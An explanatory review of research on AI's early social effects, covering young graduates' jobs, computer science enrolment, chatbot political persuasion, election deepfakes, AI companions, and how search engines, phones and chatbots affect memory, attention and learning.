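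*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) covers the job market that new American graduates faced in the summer of 2026. Including those who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate.

| Study | Young people covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US payrolls | 22–25 | Employment in exposed jobs 19% below its expected level |
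| Tucker, US government records | 22–24 | Employment down 12% in ten quarters in the most exposed industries |
| Fairlie and Wu, US household survey | Graduates, 22–25 | No significant rise in unemployment |
| Bertheau, France | 21–29 | Permanent hires down 28.3% in the most exposed jobs, 7.5% in the least |
| ifo Institute, Germany | 20–24 | Full-time employment in exposed jobs down 14% |
| Eurofound, 27 EU countries | 15–29 | Hiring slowed by similar proportions for young and older workers in jobs that use AI most |
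| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | Early career | A decline, but no greater at firms that encourage chatbots |

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American payroll data fell by only 2%, because their employment in jobs with little exposure to AI grew. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now manages a shop isn't unemployed, so Fairlie and Wu would not have detected the change. Eurofound also classified jobs by how much people use AI in them, while the ifo Institute classified them by potential exposure, which often predicts actual use poorly.

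Company announcements are weaker evidence. American employers cited AI as a reason for 116,175 planned job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, about 22% of the total, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026). But AI sounds better to investors than falling sales or overhiring in 2021, and many of these firms were restructuring anyway. The same article reports that advertised pay has risen faster in jobs exposed to AI. Changes in which jobs and levels of seniority employers advertise account for more than half of the difference.

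A lasting fall in junior hiring would be a structural change. Law firms, accountants and software companies have long given beginners the routine work and trained some of them to replace their seniors. A firm that stops doing so will eventually have to find its seniors elsewhere. Young people's prospects in jobs exposed to AI have probably worsened in several countries, but nobody has yet shown how much of this is due to AI.

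The Danish findings about tasks are firmer. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promote AI had taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking its output, and 85% of users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. A few users moved into better-paid occupations, where their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'.

### Fewer computer science students

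Fewer American students are enrolling in computer science, as if the change were permanent. Enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges and by 10.4% in graduate programmes in autumn 2026, according to *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, 2026). *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Rembert, 2026) reports declines over two years of 18.4% for undergraduates and 27.1% for graduate students.

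These two declines probably have different causes. The figures imply that graduate programmes lost about 19% of their students in the first year and 10% in the second, while the undergraduate decline roughly doubled. New enrolment of foreign students, who fill many American graduate programmes in computing, fell by 17% in the first of those years as immigration policy tightened. This explains the graduate figures better than AI does. Fear of AI is a more plausible explanation for the undergraduate decline, particularly because engineering enrolment rose by more than 6%. Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026) reports that recent computer science graduates already had 7% unemployment in 2024. It adds that only 46% of the institutions that report to the Clearinghouse had sent in their numbers.

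Enrolment reflects what 18-year-olds expect, and they have been wrong before. After the dot-com crash, the share of new American students planning to major in computer science fell by more than 60% between 2000 and 2004. Employers then complained for much of the next two decades that they couldn't find enough programmers. If today's students are wrong too, their expectations about AI will lead to a shortage of graduates around 2030, even if AI hasn't replaced anyone.

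### Can chatbots change votes?

In experiments, chatbots are good at political persuasion. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of campaign advertisements in earlier experiments. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about ten points.

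Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes a chatbot persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, made little difference. Training the model to persuade and telling it to fill its arguments with facts and evidence helped much more. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

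Persuasion by AI can also correct false beliefs. In a study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans each told GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and it argued against the theory. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

All these people had agreed to take part and were paid for their attention. Real campaigns have to find voters who will listen. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising in American general elections persuaded almost nobody on average. Suppose a campaign in a city of 500,000 voters offers everyone a chat with its AI. If 1% accept, the chat changes 4% of their votes and 40% of those changes last until election day, the campaign gains 80 votes. So even when a laboratory study measures persuasion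 accurately, the effect on an election can be tiny.

Chatbots that people already use avoid this problem, because nobody has to be persuaded to open them. Pew Research Center found that 13% of American adults get news from chatbots. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority asked four chatbots for voting advice on behalf of voters it had invented to match each party's views. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put one of two parties first, Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom or the alliance of Labour and the Greens, regardless of the voter's views. Nobody seems to have intended this. If many voters came to rely on such advice, the firms that train chatbots would gain some of the influence that newspapers and parties have had, which would be a change in structure. There is no good evidence yet of how many votes chatbots have changed this way.

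### The election wave that did not arrive

In January 2024, before elections in dozens of countries, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information, including AI-made falsehoods, as the most serious global risk of the next two years. Thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. In Slovakia, a fake recording of an opposition leader discussing how to rig the vote had spread two days before the 2023 election, which his party lost.

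Researchers who looked for AI-made election misinformation found little. The Alan Turing Institute identified 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and found no sign that they had changed a result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated that year. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half weren't meant to deceive. They thought that people could have made most of the others cheaply without AI, for instance by relabelling an old video.

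The most serious case of 2024 supports their view. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a co-ordinated TikTok campaign for a little-known candidate. The campaign relied mainly on networks of accounts and paid influencers, which had existed for years. Getting voters to believe false material seems to be a bigger obstacle than the cost of making it.

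These counts have gaps because researchers can't see private messages and can't reliably recognise text written by AI. The counts also mostly cover 2024, when AI video was easier to spot, so they are a poor guide to elections in which most voters can't tell a fake video from a real one.

### Emotional support and company

In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4%, or around ten million people, used them for companionship. Only 8% said chatbots helped their happiness, and 5% said they hurt it. The survey left out teenagers, who may use chatbots for companionship more than adults do. In a 2025 survey by the charity Common Sense Media, about a third of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions for social interaction or relationships, though that survey defined companions broadly.

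A chatbot can make someone feel less lonely for a while. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that a short talk with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a talk with a person, and more than watching videos did. The effect appeared each day for a week, which is too short to show whether people come to depend on the companion or see less of their friends.

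In the most frequently cited trial on dependence on chatbots, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to personal or other topics. These assignments made only modest differences. People who chose to use it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so the reason may be that lonely people talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all is good or bad.

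Two newer trials are more informative. At the University of British Columbia, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had about 300 first-year students spend two weeks messaging a randomly chosen fellow student, messaging a supportive chatbot, or writing a short journal entry each day. Messaging another student reduced loneliness, while the chatbot did no better than the journal. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues gave more than 3,500 British adults chatbots adjusted to seek a relationship with the user to varying degrees. After a month, people had grown more attached to the relationship-seeking versions, but emotional conversations with AI had not improved their wellbeing.

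So AI companions probably comfort people briefly but don't make them less lonely in the long run. None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether users put off marriage, lose touch with friends or stop looking for a partner, which are the kinds of changes that would reshape relationships. Few people use AI companions now, but that doesn't rule out such changes later. Only 2% of the American couples who met in 1995 met online, and meeting online has since become common.

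### What was visible after four years

In 1997, four years after the Mosaic browser came out, about a third of American adults were online and there was no visible damage to newspapers. American newspapers' advertising revenue was about $49 billion in 2000, a record at the time, and about the same in 2005, when 68% of adults used the internet. By 2020 it was less than $10 billion. Much of the money had come from small advertisements for jobs, cars and flats, which websites could offer for almost nothing.

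The internet took even longer to change shops. Amazon sold its first book in 1995, but Deming and Ong date a 25% fall in American retail sales jobs to the past decade, and think online shopping is the likely cause. In 2011, when the smartphone was four years old, Tinder did not exist and Uber served only a few cities.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix of American occupations has changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did at the same stage of the computer and the internet, and that the change began before ChatGPT. This is good evidence against an immediate upheaval, but the same test in the internet's first few years would have missed its later effects on shop assistants and journalists.

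Some effects exist long before anyone measures them. Jensen published his study of Kerala's sardine markets ten years after mobile phones began to change those markets. Economists now get payroll records within months, so large effects of AI on jobs should not go unnoticed for a decade, though effects on trust or friendship could.

A null result also depends on how small an effect a study could detect. In the first Danish study, chatbot users saved about 3% of their time. If employers had passed all of that on as higher pay, Humlum and Vestergaard would have detected it. If employers had passed on half, the raise would have been 1.5%, and their latest estimates can't rule out raises of up to 2%.

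Large effects may not follow. The telephone, for example, never transformed American family life. AI has also reached far more people in four years than the internet had, so sceptics can fairly expect results sooner. The Danish comparison should be repeated with records from 2025 and 2026. The case that AI is closing off first jobs would be much stronger if firms that use agents have cut back on beginners and similar firms that don't use agents have not.

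## Attention, memory and learning, from search engines to chatbots

Payroll records can show whether firms hire fewer beginners, but no comparable records exist for how well people remember, concentrate or learn. Researchers have to test people, usually for an hour or a few weeks, and some of the best-known results were not found again when others repeated the test.

Search engines, phones and chatbots affect their users differently. A search engine stores facts that people would otherwise have to remember, a phone can draw attention away from whatever its owner is trying to do, and a chatbot can do the reasoning for its user. If this distinction holds, people who rely on search should remember fewer facts, people should concentrate worse when they have their phones with them, and people who rely on chatbots should miss out on skills they would have gained by practice.

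### Search engines and memory

In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science* on what happens to memory when people can look things up. In one, 60 students typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected to lose the statements recalled more of them, and asking people to remember the statements made no difference. In another experiment, people recalled the names of the folders that held the statements better than the statements themselves. But the folder names were easier to recall, because there were only six, such as "facts" and "data".

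Nobody in these experiments used the internet. The Psychologist, a British magazine, pointed out that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same effect.

Another of the four experiments has replicated poorly. Sparrow and colleagues reported that after hard trivia questions, people were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", as if they were already thinking of looking up the answer. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 studies from *Science* and *Nature*, including this one. Eight failed, and the average effect was about half its original size, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). The original colour experiment had 46 participants. Camerer's team tested 234 and found a difference so small that chance alone would produce one at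 least as large about 45% of the time, according to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*.

Sparrow objected that the team had shown each word too often, made the accompanying memory task too easy to put aside, and used computer terms from 2006. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, changed all three and still did not find the effect. After hard questions, his 89 participants took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to other words.

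The finding about saved and erased statements has held up better, but Schooler and Storm (2021) reproduced it only when participants had first practised and seen that the computer saved their work. People seem to stop memorising information once they trust where it is stored, so a more dependable technology may affect memory more.

Saving one set of material before studying another helps people remember the second set better. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) reproduced this result, although one of its experiments also found that people had worse memory for what they had saved. So people who save information may be using their memory for something else rather than using it less.

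Photographs have a larger effect. In *The cost of saving*, Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman (2025) showed students works of art and later asked them to pick each one out of a set of three similar pictures. Students were right 78% of the time about works they had only looked at, and 63% of the time about works they had photographed with their own phones. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time. In a second experiment, taking screenshots reduced accuracy from 76% to 54%. Pressing a few keys takes less effort than aiming a camera, so distraction can't be the whole explanation.

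The Hechinger Report describes a 2021 study in which some people searched for information on Google while others simply read the same information on a screen. The searchers found what they needed but learned less of it, so searching may make people less likely to absorb even what they have just read.

### The phone on the desk

Ward, Duke and colleagues (2017) suggested in *Brain Drain* that having a phone nearby could make people think less well even when they weren't using it. They had 520 students silence their phones and leave them face down on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. The students then took two tests, one that required them to remember letters while solving sums and another made up of pattern puzzles. Students whose phones were in another room did best, and those with a phone on the desk did worst.

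When the students were asked how often they had thought about their phones, their most common answer was "not at all". Ward and colleagues suggest that ignoring a phone takes mental effort, even if people don't notice they're doing it. In a second experiment with 275 students, the effect on the letter test appeared even with phones switched off, and it was strongest among students who said they depended most on their phones. But the effect was never large, as the phone's location explained between 1% and 3% of the differences in students' scores.

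Ruiz Pardo and Minda used the same tests and phone positions in *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect* and found no difference. Reviews that combine many studies disagree:

| Review | Evidence | Effect of a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Böttger and colleagues | 22 studies | Worse performance overall |
| Parry | 7,093 people | Worse working memory, no effect on other abilities |
| *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions* | 33 studies, 4,368 people | None |

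Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023), in *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?*, combined studies of phones lying nearby with studies of people using them, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of a phone that nobody touches. Parry (2024), in *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?*, ran six analyses, one for each mental ability. If phones had no effect, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one analysis showing an effect by luck (1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26). But the effect appeared in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, which was one of the two abilities that Ward's theory predicted would suffer. Luck is therefore a less convincing explanation than it would be for an unexpected result. Ward told Scientific American that he thought the finding supported his theory.

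The average effect in *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions* was 0.02 standard deviations, equivalent to 0.3 points on an IQ test. Any harm from a silent phone on the desk is probably too small for most people to notice.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) ran a month-long trial with 467 adults aged 18 to 74, reported in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*. One group was to use an app to block mobile internet for the first two weeks, and the other for the last two. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer.

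Mental health, wellbeing and attention improved during the block. On one standard test, attention improved by as much as if people had become ten years younger. People also spent more time exercising, being outdoors and seeing others in person, which may explain some of the improvement.

In a widely quoted result from the trial, 91% of participants improved on at least one of mental health, wellbeing and attention. Chance alone could produce a figure nearly as high. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, 87.5% of people would improve on at least one (1 − 0.5³), or somewhat fewer if the three tend to move together. The comparison between the two groups is much better evidence.

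Only 57% of participants installed the blocking app, and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks, according to the McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Pamela Ferdinand notes in a summary that those who managed at least ten days had better attention and mental health to begin with. Participants also knew what the study was about, which could have influenced how they said they felt but is less likely to have improved their scores on an attention test.

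People may not need to give up their smartphones completely to feel better. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a week-long German trial in which some people gave up their smartphones and others used them for an hour less each day. Both groups felt better than people who changed nothing, but four months later the benefits were larger and steadier among those who had only cut back.

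### Facebook and the dispute over teenagers

Trials like these remove one person's phone but change nothing for everyone else. In a 2022 study, the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin looked at whole communities. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college over the next two and a half years. They used this gradual spread to measure the site's effect on students' mental health, much as Jensen had used the spread of mobile phones in Kerala to measure their effect on fish prices.

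Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect that earlier research had found for losing a job. A decline of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. The effect seemed to come from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. But Facebook had no news feed or phone app at the time, and the students were mostly adults, so the result may not apply to a 13-year-old on TikTok.

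The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that phones did far more damage to children. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he says that time on phones replaced playing with friends between about 2010 and 2015, and that this was the main cause of a rise in teenage anxiety and depression. In American government surveys, the share of high-school students who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28% in 2011 to 42% in 2021, then fell to 40% in 2023. He wants schools to ban phones and parents to keep children off social media until 16.

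Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers, herself included, had looked for large effects like these and mostly found small or mixed ones. Studies that followed young people over time, she wrote, tended to suggest that those already struggling used social media more. She pointed to other possible causes, including economic hardship, discrimination and the American opioid crisis.

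*Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* observes that researchers on the two sides often report correlations of similar size but disagree about how to interpret them. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt puts the correlation between social media and depression among girls at up to 0.2. Suppose that half of all teenagers are heavy users and half are unhappy. A correlation of 0.06 would then mean that 53% of heavy users and 47% of light users were unhappy, while a correlation of 0.2 would mean 60% and 40%. Even a gap of six points, which might not worry a parent, would affect a great many children across a country.

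Haidt's best argument is that such comparisons miss harm that falls on everyone. A girl who isn't on social media still suffers if her friends stay at home with their phones. An experiment by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues supports the idea that people feel trapped into using social media. American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it. But they were willing to pay $28 to have everyone at their college give it up, themselves included.

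The Facebook study is a useful test of this argument because whole colleges got the site at once, so its results should include much of the harm to students who didn't join. If distress follows a bell curve, a similar shift among high-school students would have raised the share reporting persistent sadness from 28% to about 31%. Raising it to 40% would have required a shift about four times as large. Smartphones may well do more harm than the Facebook of 2005, but nobody has shown an effect of that size. Odgers's explanations have gaps too, since teenage girls' distress also rose in Britain, which had no opioid crisis on the American scale.

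### School phone bans

Many schools have banned phones, with modest results. In the best experiment, Alp Sungu and colleagues randomly chose which classes at ten Indian colleges had to hand in their phones. Nearly 17,000 students took part. They reported in 2025 that the bans raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations on average, and by more among weaker students.

David Figlio and Umut Özek found that suspensions in a large Florida school district rose in the first year of a cellphone ban, especially among Black students, as teachers began to enforce it. By the second year, suspensions had mostly returned to normal and test scores had risen by about one percentile. Students also had fewer unexcused absences, which may explain part of the gain.

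Effects on mental health are less clear. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English secondary schools and reported in 2025 that wellbeing was no better where schools restricted phones. The pupils used their phones less at school but not significantly less over the whole day. But the study compared schools at one point in time, so schools with worse problems may have chosen strict rules. In Norway, Sara Abrahamsson compared schools that introduced bans in different years and found less bullying after the bans, and fewer visits by girls to specialists for psychological problems.

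These results fit the idea that phones compete for attention. Removing phones from a lesson helps pupils learn slightly more in it, but has no reliable effect on how they feel, perhaps because most get their phones back when school ends.

### Practising with a chatbot

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on chatbots and learning, with about 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, students practised problems and then took an exam on the same material without help. One group practised with only their notes and textbooks. A second group also had GPT-4, in a window much like ChatGPT's. A third group had a tutoring version of GPT-4 that was instructed to give hints instead of answers and was supplied with teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes.

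Students who practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, and students who used the tutor scored 127% higher. But in the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same. The tutor largely avoided the harm, but students who used it learned no more than they would have from a textbook.

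Many students with the ordinary chatbot asked for the answer, and they didn't think they had learned less. GPT-4 was also wrong about half the time on these problems, so some students may have learned its mistakes. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, which removes that problem but makes copying more tempting.

Good evidence of this kind is scarce. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review from March 2026, found 20 studies that could test cause and effect (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026). By November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) had collected 1,686 papers on AI in education, 52 of which met that standard. Most of the newer studies are of university students. The table shows how much the results vary.

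| Study | Students | How they used AI | Result on a later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000, Türkiye | Ordinary chatbot for practice | 17% lower |
| Barcaui | 85, Brazil | ChatGPT to prepare a presentation | Lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211, United States | Chatbot to study a new topic and write an essay | Higher at once and a week later |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | 6,997, United States | Hints and explanations in mathematics | No overall difference |
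| LearnLM Team and Fab AI | 1,423, Sierra Leone | Guided lessons in pairs, with a teacher | Higher by 0.26 standard deviations |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Teachers there set the goals and led class discussions, so the result shows what AI can add to a well-planned lesson, not what a child would learn from a chatbot alone. In Barcaui's study, students with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours preparing and the others spent 5.8. The ChatGPT group may have remembered less because they studied less, which is a simpler explanation than lost reasoning.

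Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use has consistent effects. It is plausible, but not proven, that the way students use AI causes this difference. In the study by Contractor and Reyes, students who mainly had AI explain things kept more of their gains than those who mainly had it draft their essays. But the students chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

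Withholding answers is not always better, either. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, 199 American college students practised with GPT-5. Those who got the correct answer and an explanation straight away did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. The Turkish tutor may have worked because teachers had written its guidance, and not just because it withheld answers.

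How students behave outside experiments may matter more. Rismanchian and colleagues studied 3.2 million records from ALEKS, a mathematics website used in American schools and colleges. Some of its problems are in text, which is easy to paste into a chatbot, while others use graphs, which were harder to copy. After ChatGPT's release, older students began spending less time on text problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of getting text problems right fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. A drop of that size would take a student from 80% right (odds of four to one) to 75% (three to one).

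Students are poor judges of how much a chatbot helps them learn. Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 study two passages using a chatbot, notes, or both. The pupils preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it more helpful, but they understood and remembered the least when they used only the chatbot. Asking people whether AI helps them, as Pew did, therefore can't show whether they are learning.

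### Your brain on ChatGPT

A much smaller study got far more attention. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 55 students and university staff write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while sensors on their heads recorded their brains' electrical activity. Soon after the first essay, 83% of the ChatGPT group couldn't quote a sentence from what they had written, compared with 11% of each of the other groups. The ChatGPT group's recordings also showed weaker connections between brain regions. Some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was damaging people's brains.

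The study is reasonable evidence that people who have a chatbot write an essay don't learn much from the essay, but not that they have lost an ability they had before. Each group had only about 18 people, and only 18 people in all returned for a final session, in which those who had used ChatGPT worked without it and some of the others tried it. Weaker brain connectivity during a task may only mean that the task was easier. The ChatGPT users' failure to quote their essays is less surprising than it sounds, since people are less likely to remember sentences they didn't compose. The researchers asked journalists not to write that AI was making people stupid.

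Better evidence for a lost ability comes from hospitals. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one growth that could turn into cancer in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The doctors were experienced and were examining real patients. But the number of colonoscopies had also risen, so tiredness or a change in the mix of patients might explain some of the fall.

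### Storing facts or doing the reasoning?

Two of these experiments compared chatbots with search engines. In the MIT study, people who used a search engine remembered their essays as well as people who had no help. In a German study by Stadler and colleagues, 91 university students had 20 minutes to research a scientific question and recommend what to do. Those who used ChatGPT found the work easier than those who used Google, but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. People using a search engine still have to compare sources and decide which to believe, and the ChatGPT users seem to have skipped this step.

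Both studies are small and used early models, but they support a distinction between storing facts and doing the reasoning. That distinction depends more on how people use a tool than on the tool itself. Contractor and Reyes found that people could learn from the same kind of chatbot that had lowered exam scores in Türkiye, and a search engine can do a student's reasoning if it leads to a worked solution or an AI summary. A pupil who gets a notification while using a chatbot on a phone to finish an essay faces all three problems at once.

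Attention fits the pattern less well than memory or reasoning. Moving phones to another room seems to help very little, so having them within reach is probably not the main source of harm. Blocking the internet for two weeks helped more, perhaps because people spent the time on sleep, exercise and company. Phones may therefore affect the mind mostly by replacing other activities. Chatbots can do the same, since a student who uses one to finish an assignment in half the time gets half the practice.

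An adult at work may lose nothing by doing less of the reasoning. An accountant who has AI draft a routine letter needs the letter, not practice at writing it. A student's essay, however, is useful only as practice. So the same use of AI can be sensible in an office and harmful in a classroom, and results from students don't easily apply to the workplace. Doing less of the reasoning becomes a problem for adults when they have to check the AI's work or manage without it, as the Polish doctors did.

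### Writing and calculators

People have long worried that tools would weaken the mind. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will damage memory and give people only the appearance of wisdom. Lurie and colleagues note that printing raised similar fears. Defenders of AI often answer that writing turned out well.

Socrates may have been right that writing would weaken memory. Few people today could recite a long poem by heart, as performers in ancient Greece did for a living. Literate societies lost some of that skill but gained science, law and history in exchange, which shows that such a loss can be worth it. However, Plato's readers needed years of mental training to learn to read, while using a chatbot takes almost none.

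Calculators are a better comparison because researchers measured their effect on pupils' skills. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies. In most school years, pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and often improved them. The exception was American fourth grade, around age nine, where steady calculator use seemed to hold average pupils back. Those children were still learning basic arithmetic, so the calculator was doing the work they needed to practise.

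The chatbot studies also suggest that AI does most harm when it does what the student is supposed to be learning. This was easy to avoid with calculators, because they do arithmetic and leave the user to work out what to calculate. Schools could teach arithmetic first and allow calculators later, or set one exam paper with them and one without. A chatbot can read the problem, choose the method, do the calculation and explain the result, so there is no similar point in a child's education after which it does only the easy part.

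Schools can still have pupils write and solve problems under supervision, as they did before ChatGPT. Schools know much less about how years of doing homework with a chatbot will affect pupils. The longest follow-up in the table is 45 days, while a child who started school at five in the autumn of 2023 won't finish until about 2036.
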